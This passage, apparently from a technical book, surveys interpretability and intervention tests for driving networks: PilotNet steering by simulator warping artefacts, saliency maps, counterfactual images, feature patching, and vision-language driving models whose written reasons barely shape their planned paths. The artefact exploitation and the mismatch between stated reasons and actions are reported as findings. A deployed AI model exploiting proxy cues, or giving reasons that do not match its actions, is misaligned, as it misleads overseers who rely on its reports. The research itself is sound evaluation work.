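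These agents learned by trial and error instead of copying a driver, and an Atari screen is far simpler than a road, so we can't use these results to estimate how often claims about PilotNet would fail. But they show that a pattern that looks convincing in saliency maps can disappear when someone measures it. The published PilotNet maps have been checked less in this way, since the shift test moved all the highlighted objects at once.

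### Using maps to find hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues would keep saliency maps as "an exploratory tool". For each idea that a map prompts, they suggest writing down three things: what is highlighted, what the network has supposedly learned, and how it should therefore behave. For PilotNet on the street without lane markings, these might be that the parked cars are highlighted, that the network has learned to treat them as the edge of the road, and that it will therefore steer further left when they stand further out. Moving the cars in the image would show whether the predicted steering is right.

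This is a good use for a method as fast as VisualBackProp. An engineer can look through maps from hours of driving and pick out frames where the map highlights something odd. Testing every object in every frame by changing it would take far longer. The Amidar score shows that such a search can find a real and unexpected cue. But most highlighted blobs failed Kim and Canny's masking test, so many of the leads will also be false.

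False leads waste some time, but a missed cue is more dangerous because nobody tests it. Since saliency maps can't highlight the car's speed, the weather or an absent red light, engineers need other sources of hypotheses. One is the list of the network's inputs. Another is how the training images were made, since any regular trace left by the camera or image-editing software may help predict the steering.

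## The PilotNet versions that steered by image artefacts

In 2019, some versions of PilotNet learned to steer by traces that NVIDIA's software had left in the training images. They kept improving in simulation but drove the test car worse. NVIDIA had been making saliency maps for at least two years by then. In their 2020 history, Bojarski and colleagues explain how they found, measured and removed the fault.

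### Better in simulation, worse on the road

NVIDIA's simulator warped frames from recorded human drives. At first, the PilotNet versions that did well in the simulator also did well on the road, so the engineers trusted the simulated scores. By mid-2019, they had added training data, adjusted the network's design and changed how they sampled the data. The distance between failures in simulation kept rising, but driving on the road became less stable.

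The problem came to light because the test recordings accidentally included some lane changes. Networks trained only to stay in their lane reproduced the human's lane changes perfectly. A view of a highway with several free lanes doesn't show which one the driver is about to choose, so the networks must have been getting the human's path from something other than the road.

These versions of PilotNet were steering by the distortion that the simulator created when it warped images. Suppose the human has moved one metre to the right at the start of a lane change, while the simulated car is still in the middle of the old lane. The simulator warps the human's frame to imitate the view from one metre further left. The warp makes poles and other upright objects lean, and the lean shows how far the view has shifted and in which direction. In training, the engineers had paired each shifted image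 with the path back to where the human drove, so the network had learned to steer right when objects leaned this way. It did so until the car reached the human's path and the distortion disappeared.

This distortion is absent on a real road, however far the car strays. PilotNet did warp live images to correct for the camera's mounting position, but that correction stayed the same wherever the car was in its lane. A network that relied on the distortion therefore had no cue to steer back.

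Bojarski and colleagues describe these networks as cheating and call the effect "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA. They had unintentionally encouraged it by repeatedly choosing the designs that scored best in simulation, which also favoured the networks that made most use of the artefacts.

Networks also steered by artefacts in synthetic images of a perfectly flat world, where the flat-ground assumption is correct and no objects stick up and lean. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that networks can use pixel-level effects that people can't see, but didn't identify those effects. One candidate is blur. A pixel in the warped image usually falls between pixels in the original, so the software has to blend neighbouring values.

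The engineers had checked their warping software by moving a camera between two known positions, warping one image to match the other and subtracting the two. They accepted the warp when the differences were near zero. This checks the geometry well, but a network may still have been able to use the small differences that remained.

The artefacts resemble the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example of causal confusion, except that a closed-loop test would expose a network that relied on the light. Although NVIDIA's simulator was also closed-loop, it recreated the artefacts at every step, and they always indicated the way back to a path that a competent human had driven.

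*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a similar failure in a network that distinguishes real photographs from generated ones. All the real photographs had passed through one service's image processing, and the generated ones through another's. The network learned to use traces of that processing. The held-out images contained the same traces, so its score on them didn't reveal the problem.

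### Driving the same road twice

To measure the effect, Bojarski and colleagues recorded two human drives along the same lane of the Garden State Parkway. The driver kept near the left edge of the lane on the first drive and near the right edge on the second. The engineers then ran each network in simulation on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should keep to the middle of the lane both times, while one that steers by the artefacts should drift towards the side where the human drove. The MAPA score measures this drift:

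MAPA score = ½ × | (y_L − y_avg) / y_HL + (y_R − y_avg) / y_HR | × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre on the left-hand and right-hand recordings, and y_avg is the average of the two. The human's average distances are y_HL and y_HR. Distances are positive to the left and negative to the right.

In Bojarski and colleagues' example, the human drives 1 metre to the left and then 1 metre to the right, and the network drives half a metre to the same side each time. The average, y_avg, is zero, so the score is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 50%. The table adds other cases in which the human drives the same way.

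| Network's position on the left-hand recording (m) | Network's position on the right-hand recording (m) | MAPA score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| +0.3 | +0.3 | 0% |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
| +0.8 | −0.2 | 50% |
| +1.0 | −1.0 | 100% |

Subtracting y_avg removes any constant pull to one side. The network in the second row always drives 30 centimetres too far left, but it scores 0% because it doesn't follow the human. So a low score doesn't mean a network drives well.

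Bojarski and colleagues wanted a score of 100% to mean that the network drives exactly like the human, but the formula guarantees this only if the human stays equally far from the centre on both drives. If the human is 1 metre left of the centre on the first drive and half a metre right of it on the second, a network that copies both positions exactly scores 112.5%.

The test is informative because it changes the artefacts while keeping the road almost the same. When the simulated car is in the middle of the lane, both recordings should give nearly the same view, but the software has warped one image to the right and the other to the left. Traffic and light would have differed somewhat between the two drives, but that can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained with different labels hardly followed the human at all.

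### Why new labels fixed it

Networks trained on the human's path often scored above 50%. The scores fell below 5% when the target was the labelled lane centre. Bojarski and colleagues report that these networks also drove excellently on the road, but give no figures for that comparison.

Suppose the driver was 20 centimetres to the right of the lane centre when the camera recorded a frame, and the software shifts the view another 50 centimetres to the right. The network can infer only the 50-centimetre shift from the distortion, but it can infer the full 70 centimetres from the lane lines, which is why the labels mattered so much.

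| Training target | Correct move | Move suggested by the distortion | Move suggested by the lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's path | 50 cm left | 50 cm left | 70 cm left |
| Lane centre | 70 cm left | 50 cm left | 70 cm left |

When the training target is the human's path, the network can predict it exactly from the distortion but not from the lane lines, so training favours the distortion. When the target is the lane centre, the network can predict it from the lane lines, and relying on the distortion would produce an error equal to the driver's distance from the centre.

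We can estimate the size of this advantage from the figures for human drivers and the first PilotNet. Drivers typically strayed about 20 centimetres from the lane centre, and the software's shifts had twice that spread. If we ignore rotations and assume a network could measure either cue perfectly, its typical error with the human's path as the target would be zero using the distortion and about 18 centimetres using the lane lines. If the target were the lane centre instead, the error would be 20 centimetres using the distortion and zero using the lane lines.

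The engineers also made the distortion less useful by picking one of the car's cameras, usually from three, at random for each training image. They then warped its image to the desired position. Because the cameras were in different places, the same final view could have different distortions.

The artefacts can still serve as a cue despite both measures. In the estimate above, the software's shift still accounts for 80% of the variation in the distance to the lane centre. If snow or worn paint hid the lane, the distortion might be the best cue left in a training image. The MAPA test used a multi-lane highway, so a low score there doesn't show what a network would do on a road where the lane is hard to see.

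The driver-assistance company Comma.ai tried a different solution to the same problem. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained driving networks in two kinds of simulator, one that warps recorded video and one that generates the scene with a learned model. They found that a network could exploit the warping artefacts because these correlate with how far the car has moved. They therefore limited the information that the network could extract from the images to about 700 bits, whereas the input image of the later PilotNet contains about 567,000 bits at eight bits per colour value. This limit forces the network to discard most details, ideally including the artefacts.

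### What a saliency map could have shown

A saliency map might have given early warning of the visible distortions, for example by highlighting leaning poles in a warped image and leaving the lane lines dark. But Bojarski and colleagues don't report any maps of the affected networks, and they don't credit saliency maps with the discovery. The unexpected lane changes and poor driving on the road led them to the cause.

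They recommend visualisation for finding hidden bugs, because a network with a fault in its design or training often still works fairly well. They also recommend plotting performance against the amount of training data. Here, a plot of simulated driving scores could have been falsely reassuring, because those scores were rising.

The pixel-level artefacts would have been much harder to notice on a saliency map. Blur from warping changes the image most at sharp edges, and lane lines are among the sharpest edges on a road. A network that measured the blur along a lane line could produce the same highlight as one that used the line's position, because a highlight doesn't show which feature the network uses at that location. The map would then have looked like good evidence that the network was following the lane.

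Experiments with other image networks suggest that this is a serious problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. They made some of these networks rely on an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). To confirm this, they added the cue to images that lacked it and checked that the network's answer changed to the category associated with the cue at least 85% of the time.

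They then made saliency maps with four gradient-based methods. For networks that relied on the tag, the maps were 0.65 to 0.81 similar to an ideal map showing only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur. The maps also gave false positives. When a network that did not rely on the tag received a tagged image, its map was still 0.46 to 0.61 similar to the ideal map.

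*Feature salience* (2026) reports the same kind of false alarm with watermarks, which stood out in the saliency maps of five methods even when the network had trained on images without watermarks. A highlighted pole would therefore not have proved that PilotNet used the pole's lean to steer.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge whether a network that classifies dog breeds was fit for use. When participants didn't know about the spurious cue in advance, no type of explanation led them to clearly reject the faulty networks. Even participants who had been warned about possible spurious cues didn't clearly reject these networks when they used saliency maps. NVIDIA's engineers also didn't know what to look for before they noticed the lane changes.

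These experiments used image classifiers and didn't include VisualBackProp, so they can't show exactly what NVIDIA's maps would have revealed. But the difficulty with invisible cues is general. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that most studies of saliency maps assume people can see the misleading cue. For example, networks can tell a person's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that make this possible.

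### Las Vegas and the low sun

Two other failures may have involved spurious cues, but the evidence is weaker because nobody varied the suspected cue by itself. In one, PilotNet had trouble at the 2017 Las Vegas demonstration after the sun came out and the fencing and banners changed.

Kurczewski (2017), who rode in the Audi for Cars.com, described a short course with a long corner at each end, an S-shaped curve between them and some loose gravel. An Audi manager said before the ride that the car "didn't know anything" until four days earlier. On such a course, a particular banner might always come into view just before the same corner. It would then predict the driver's steering about as well as the edge of the road does, so a network could learn to turn when the banner appeared and would then steer wrongly if someone moved it.

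However, the network may have been using sensible cues whose appearance had changed, which would be ordinary distribution shift. A fence marks the edge of the track, so it is reasonable to steer by it, but a new fence might not have resembled the old one. Sunshine after the rain would also have dried the ground and added shadows. The on-site retraining would probably have fixed the problem in either case, so its success doesn't show which explanation is correct.

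The DAVE truck's tendency to drive towards a low sun also has more than one possible explanation, and it is unclear how often this happened. LeCun and colleagues wrote that the truck "occasionally" made wrong decisions with the sun in view, while the 2020 history changed this to "frequently", and neither gives a count.

The network may have learned to treat brightness as a sign of open ground. In a cluttered back yard, trees and walls block the sky, so a bright patch often marks a gap that a driver would steer through. LeCun and colleagues recorded the training data in winter, when the sun was low, so the network had many chances to learn this link.

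Alternatively, the sun may have hidden the obstacles. The cameras adjusted their brightness automatically, and Net-Scale Technologies reported that driving into sunlight made the foreground very dark and objects hard to recognise. The drivers had gone straight whenever no obstacle was near, so a network that couldn't detect an obstacle would probably go straight too. A truck already facing the sun would then seem to be steering towards it.

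NYU's project page for DAVE describes a video in which the truck is "startled by the sun at first" but avoids an obstacle once the sun disappears behind it. This fits both explanations, because blocking the sun removes the bright patch and also lets the camera brighten the foreground. If the sun were off to one side, attraction to brightness would make the truck turn towards it, whereas a foreground too dark to show obstacles would make it continue straight. Someone could test the two effects separately by adding a bright spot to one copy of an image, darkening another copy, and comparing the steering commands.

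## Experiments that can establish reliance

The most direct test of reliance is an intervention, which means changing a feature to see whether the output changes. It is difficult to hold everything else fixed. Kim and Canny's masking added black shapes to the image, and NVIDIA's shift test added seams. NVIDIA's two drives along the same lane added neither, but they could test only one suspected cue. Other researchers have tried to make cleaner changes to the image, the other inputs and the activations inside the network.

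### Removing an object from the scene

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, tried to identify the vehicle or pedestrian that made a driver stop. They trained a network to classify the driver's behaviour as Go or Stop from three video frames covering about a second. Stop also included giving way and steering around something. When the network's output for a scene is Stop, their software follows these steps:

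1. Detect every vehicle and pedestrian, and track each one through the frames.
2. Remove one of them and run the network again.
3. Put it back, and do the same with each of the others.
4. Choose the object whose removal gives the highest score for Go.

To remove an object, the software masks its pixels instead of painting a black patch over them. The network's partial convolutional layers take the mask along with the image and compute their activations only from pixels outside the masked area. The network also averages separate descriptions of all the tracked objects, and the software leaves the removed object out of that average.

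To get the network used to these gaps, Li and colleagues removed a random object from Go examples during training. They kept the label because a driver who passes a pedestrian on the pavement without stopping would presumably have kept going without the pedestrian too. They couldn't do this with Stop examples, because the removed object might have been the reason for stopping.

The test used recordings in which people had marked the object that made the driver stop or swerve. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over ten thresholds for how closely the box the method chose had to match the marked one.

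| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Predicted driver gaze | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| Largest attention weight | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Attention, then masking | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Object removal | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

The two methods that changed the image and ran the network again did best in all four situations. In congestion, the object with the largest attention weight was hardly more likely to be the right one than a randomly chosen object.

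The percentages don't directly measure how well removal detects reliance, because people marked what had stopped the driver, while removal identifies what changes the network's score. If the network had learned to stop for the wrong object, removal could correctly identify that object and the result would still count as an error.

The way the software removes an object can also distort the result. In one scene, removing any one of a group of pedestrians gave a high score for Go, although the others were still in the way. Li and colleagues suspected that the mask also weakened the network's response to the neighbouring pedestrians, because deeper layers combine information from wider areas. When they instead filled each gap with plausible background and used ordinary convolutions, the scores fell.

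Like masking, removal can miss a cause when another cause would produce the same output. If the vehicle is stopped behind another car at a red light, for example, removing the car may not change the output. The method tests only vehicles and pedestrians, so it could not identify the light either. *DROID* (2021) uses the same procedure with a different model of driver behaviour.

Newer image editors leave fewer traces. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools for removing objects from driving images. Five people rated the results. The best tool, which also removes shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61 out of 5, and the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. Manalu and colleagues still had to check the images by hand and discard some, such as those where a car was gone but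 the red glare of its tail lights remained.

### Searching for an image that changes the decision

Researchers can also start with a different output and search for a small, meaningful change to the image that produces it. The changed image is called a counterfactual explanation. In *STEEX*, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022) generated such images for a network that classifies street scenes as Move Forward or Stop.

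A search over individual pixels would usually find an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern that changes the output but that people can't see. Jacob and colleagues therefore searched only among images that a generator network can produce. Their software first divides the scene into classes such as road, car and traffic light. It then describes the appearance of each class with a code, which is a list of numbers. The generator rebuilds the image from the layout and the codes. The search keeps the layout S fixed and changes the codes z to minimise:

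loss( M(G(S, z)), target decision ) + λ · Σ_c ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖²

Here G is the generator, M is the network under test, and z_c⁰ is the original code for class c. The first term shrinks as the network's output approaches the target decision. The second term, with weight λ, keeps the codes close to their original values. A user can also restrict the search to certain classes.

In one scene where the network's output was Stop, the search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car in front, which left it unclear whether both changes were necessary. When Jacob and colleagues allowed only the traffic light to change, the output still became Move Forward, although a stopped car blocked the way. When they allowed only the buildings to change, green or red gleams on the facades were enough to change the decision.

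The useful information in a counterfactual image is which parts changed and by how much. The image's existence alone is not very informative, because the search succeeded more than 99.5% of the time for every classifier tested. The facade result shows that the network can respond to coloured light on buildings, but it doesn't measure how often such light affects the network on real streets.

Other parts of the image may also change slightly, because the generator doesn't rebuild the original photograph perfectly. Comparing the counterfactual with the rebuilt image from before the search is cleaner, since both contain the generator's errors. STEEX has only one code per class, so it can't change one car's appearance without changing the others', and it can't move anything.

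Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, used a generator that represents a scene as 40 blobs. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, shape and angle, plus a code for its appearance. The search can therefore move, add or remove individual objects. Its penalty is:

Σ_k ( ‖φ_k − φ_k⁰‖₁ + ‖ψ_k − ψ_k⁰‖₁ )

For each blob k, φ contains the five spatial numbers and ψ the appearance code. The penalty is the sum of the absolute changes to these values. With a squared penalty like the one in STEEX, changing one number by 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while changing four numbers by 1 each adds only 4, so the search tends to make many small changes. With absolute values, both add 4, so the search can more easily settle on one clear change.

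For a network that predicted whether the car could go left, moving a yellow car further left or adding a double line to the road reversed the prediction. In another scene, the network's output was not Stop even though the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on. The output changed when the search moved that car closer and made its brake lights stand out more. It also changed when the search added another car with its brake lights on, a result that Zemni and colleagues had not expected.

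Zemni and colleagues then tested whether counterfactual images help people understand a network. They deliberately trained a flawed "turn right" classifier, in which cars on the left could also affect the decision. Forty people saw images with the network's decisions, and half of them also saw counterfactual images. All forty then predicted its decisions on new images without explanations. The group that had seen counterfactuals was right 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others. When asked to describe the network, 65% of the counterfactual group and nobody in the other group used the word "left", which the researchers counted as finding the flaw.

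This result is better than what people achieved with saliency maps in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study. But the tasks were different, and no group in Zemni and colleagues' study saw saliency maps, so we can't compare the two kinds of explanation directly. These driving networks also chose between categories, whereas PilotNet outputs a curvature. An engineer would therefore have to set a target curvature for PilotNet, such as zero for a frame where the network's command is −0.020.

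### Swapping inputs and editing images

Gagvani and colleagues measured how much their planner depended on the image, the route command and the car's past motion by recombining these inputs. They ran the planner on 9,000 images, pairing each with every combination of three route commands (left, straight and right) and two motion histories (stationary and driving steadily at about 6 metres per second), for a total of 54,000 runs.

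For each run, they recorded the planner's internal features, which they extracted with a sparse autoencoder. They then used analysis of variance to divide the variation in these features among the inputs. An interaction is the part of the variation that arises because the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a feature is active only when the image shows a red light and the car is moving:

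| | Stationary | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| No red light | 0 | 0 |
| Red light | 0 | 4 |

The overall average is 1, and the squared differences from it add up to 12. The two row averages are 0 and 2, so the image by itself explains 4 of the 12. The car's motion explains another 4, and their interaction explains the remaining 4. The image by itself therefore explains only a third of the variation, although the feature would never be active without the red light.

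In the planner, the shares were as follows:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image | 14.3% |
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Ego history | 24.0% |
| Intent and ego history together | 16.9% |
| Image and intent together | 7.2% |
| Image and ego history together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The interactions that involve the image add another 18.5% to its direct share. The internal features therefore depended on the image, but the analysis didn't cover the planned path, so it doesn't show that the image determined a third of the driving. The shares would probably differ in ordinary driving, where the route is straight most of the time. Some combinations were also unrealistic, such as an image from a fast road with the history of a stationary car.

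Gagvani and colleagues also edited the images while keeping the route and ego history fixed. For each of 1,000 scenes, an object detector listed the visible objects, and a vision-language model suggested at most one change from an approved list. An image editor then made the change. This produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 95 in which a red light turned green, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign.

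In one example, changing the light to red made the planner stop instead of driving on. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. Because the other inputs stayed the same, the image edits must have caused these changes.

Changes in the planned path might not have come from the intended object, because the editor sometimes altered other things. In one failed edit, it put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. Gagvani and colleagues also list as a failure an edit in which a clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the path. But if the image was realistic, that result may reveal a weakness in the planner rather than in the editing. Excluding such cases would make the planner seem more responsive to stop signs than it is.

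### Changing features inside the network

Image edits show that something in the scene affects the output, but not how the network represents it. The activation of a single node is hard to interpret because the node may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a list of features, z, of which only a few are active at a time:

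z = ReLU( TopK( W·x ) )

x̂ = D·z

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. D converts the features back into activations. Training adjusts W and D to make x̂ as close to x as possible, and it doesn't change the driving network.

Suppose a layer has only two nodes. A car ahead adds (1, 0) to their activations, a red light adds (0, 1) and a bend adds (1, 1). If the activations are (3, 3) and only one feature may be active, the autoencoder represents them as a bend with strength 3. The scene might instead contain a car and a red light, so an exact reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features correspond to what is in the scene.

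Motzkus and Bernhard trained autoencoders on the trajectory-scoring model GTRS. The one they chose for further analysis had 256 features, up to 64 of them active at a time. GTRS has separate outputs, called heads, for properties such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. To measure how strongly feature i affects head h, they used activation patching:

effect of i on h = average of | f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ replaced by z̄ᵢ) |

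Here f_h is the score from head h, and z̄ᵢ is the feature's average value over the dataset. Suppose a feature's value is 3 in one scene and 1 on average, and replacing the 3 with 1 lowers a head's score from 0.9 to 0.6. The effect in that scene is 0.3. The formula uses absolute values, so it measures the size of the effect but not whether the feature raises or lowers the score.

Patching every feature in every scene takes a lot of computation, so Motzkus and Bernhard first estimated the effects by multiplying the gradient of the score by (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ), a shortcut called attribution patching. They then patched only the features with the largest estimates. Like a gradient map, the shortcut can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off at its present value.

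They then set features 177, 59 and 71 to zero in every scene. They chose 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with 177 and also affected several heads. The table shows the driving scores on NAVSIM, a set of tests based on recorded drives. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | Autoencoder, unchanged | Three features set to zero |
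|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the correct direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The modified model also did better than the original, which had an overall score of 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder had lowered that score to 0.496. The modified model drove more cautiously and made less progress, which may explain some of the improvement in safety.

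The result shows that the three features influenced which trajectory GTRS chose, but it is less clear that they had more influence than other features. An autoencoder with 1,024 features raised the score to 0.552 without any suppression, while one with 128 features lowered it to 0.418. Small errors in reconstructing the activations can therefore change the score by as much as the suppression did. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report suppressing three randomly chosen features, which would have been a useful comparison. They also don't say what in a scene activates the three features, so we don't know what the features represent.

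Gagvani and colleagues amplified features instead of suppressing them. They increased one feature at a time, in the 64 scenes where it was most active, and ran the rest of the planner. Amplifying feature 137 had the strongest reliable effect on braking, increasing it in every scene. Yet this feature belongs to a group that is most active when the car is driving straight at high speed. Someone who named it from those scenes might call it "fast road" and miss its effect on braking.

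They also compared each feature's response to image edits with its effect on braking. If the planner brakes for a red light through a certain feature, turning the light red should activate that feature, and amplifying it should increase braking. Across three kinds of edit that should make a car stop, the two effects had matching signs in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so the response to the edit explained only about 3% of the variation in the braking effect. Many features that responded to the edits apparently had little effect on braking.

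The warning was even clearer for curvature, which is closer to what PilotNet outputs. Gagvani and colleagues measured whether each feature was more active when the planned path curved more, then whether amplifying the feature made the path curve more. The two measures had the same sign for only 40.3% of features, and the correlation between them was −0.289. A feature that is active on bends therefore does not necessarily make the car turn.

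### How the methods compare

| Method | Is the altered input realistic? | Does only one thing change? | Is the result closed-loop? | Who names the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object removal | Partly: the object leaves a gap | Not always: neighbouring objects can be affected | No | An object detector, from a fixed list |
| Counterfactual images | Usually, but the generator makes errors | Only if the user restricts the search | No | A person comparing two images |
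| Input swapping | The images are real, but some combinations are not | Yes, one whole input at a time | No | The researcher, from the list of inputs |
| Image edits | Usually, though some edits fail | Not always: the editor can alter other objects | No | The researcher, from a list of allowed edits |
| Changing internal features | The image is unchanged, but the activations may be unusual | One feature, which may combine several things | No | A person looking at scenes that activate it |

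None of these experiments let the altered network keep driving, so they can't show whether a small change in one plan would fade or grow over time. Motzkus and Bernhard refer to better closed-loop behaviour, but they also describe NAVSIM as an open-loop test. NVIDIA's two-drive test, by contrast, ran in a closed-loop simulator.

There is also a trade-off between clean tests and unexpected discoveries. Removing a car or adding a stop sign tests an idea someone already has. A counterfactual search can find cues nobody thought of, such as gleams on buildings, but only if its generator can produce them. A generator would probably smooth away the tiny traces of image warping that misled PilotNet. An autoencoder might have picked them up as a feature, but people looking at the images might not have been able to identify it.

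### A real effect can come from a bad cue

If a controlled change alters the output, the network relies on whatever changed, but that doesn't mean it should. In de Haan and colleagues' example, switching on the dashboard light would make network A brake, which would prove that it relies on the wrong cue. The coloured gleams in STEEX are a similar case in a real network.

Motzkus and Bernhard found that a feature in GTRS for a car close ahead affects the score for obeying traffic lights. They attribute this to a correlation in the data, since a car close ahead often means that there is a junction or a traffic light. The effect on the score is real, but the network can't determine the light's colour from the presence of a car ahead. The cue is also absent when the road ahead is clear, even if the light is red.

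To judge a cue, we also need to know how a competent driver would respond to the same change. A driver should change the plan when a pedestrian steps into the road, but not when a red reflection appears on a building. A network can fail by responding when it shouldn't or by not responding when it should, and most of Theodoridis and colleagues' models failed to respond to inserted pedestrians. Driving scores can also help us judge a cue. Setting the three features in GTRS to zero improved most of the scores, which suggests that the features' overall influence was harmful, whatever they represent.

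Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one, because the network may have a substitute for the feature or may use it only in other situations.

### Do the models' written reasons pass these tests?

Researchers can also test the reasons that models such as Alpamayo write, by changing the text and keeping the images fixed. The results so far are mixed. Manalu and colleagues rewrote the reasons of four models and subtracted the effect of harmless rewording. The effect was largest in Alpamayo 1.5, where reversing the stated decision moved the path 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. In ORION, another of the four, reversing the decision had no more effect than rewording it.

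Agreement between a model's stated reason and its path doesn't establish that the path relies on the reason. In 187 of 202 scenes, AutoVLA's path went in the direction stated in its text, but the path depended more on whether there was any text than on most of the text's content. Alpamayo 1.5 went in the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected from a coin toss.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator. When the researchers inserted text describing a car ahead, although the road was empty, Alpamayo 1.5 travelled 20 metres less than usual in six seconds. They caution that the effect may be smaller on real images, because Alpamayo had not trained on simulated ones. ORION's path depended on the text but not on its meaning. A text that reduced the planned distance reduced it just as much with its words in random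 order, and repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the written reasons had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5's path, which conflicts with both of these studies. The unfamiliar simulator may explain the large effect in VLADriveBench, but not the smaller one that Manalu and colleagues measured on real recordings.

A model can also give a correct reason and still plan a dangerous path. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) slightly altered the text input that models receive along with the images. One model still wrote that the car should stay stopped because of a red light and pedestrians, but its planned path moved the car.
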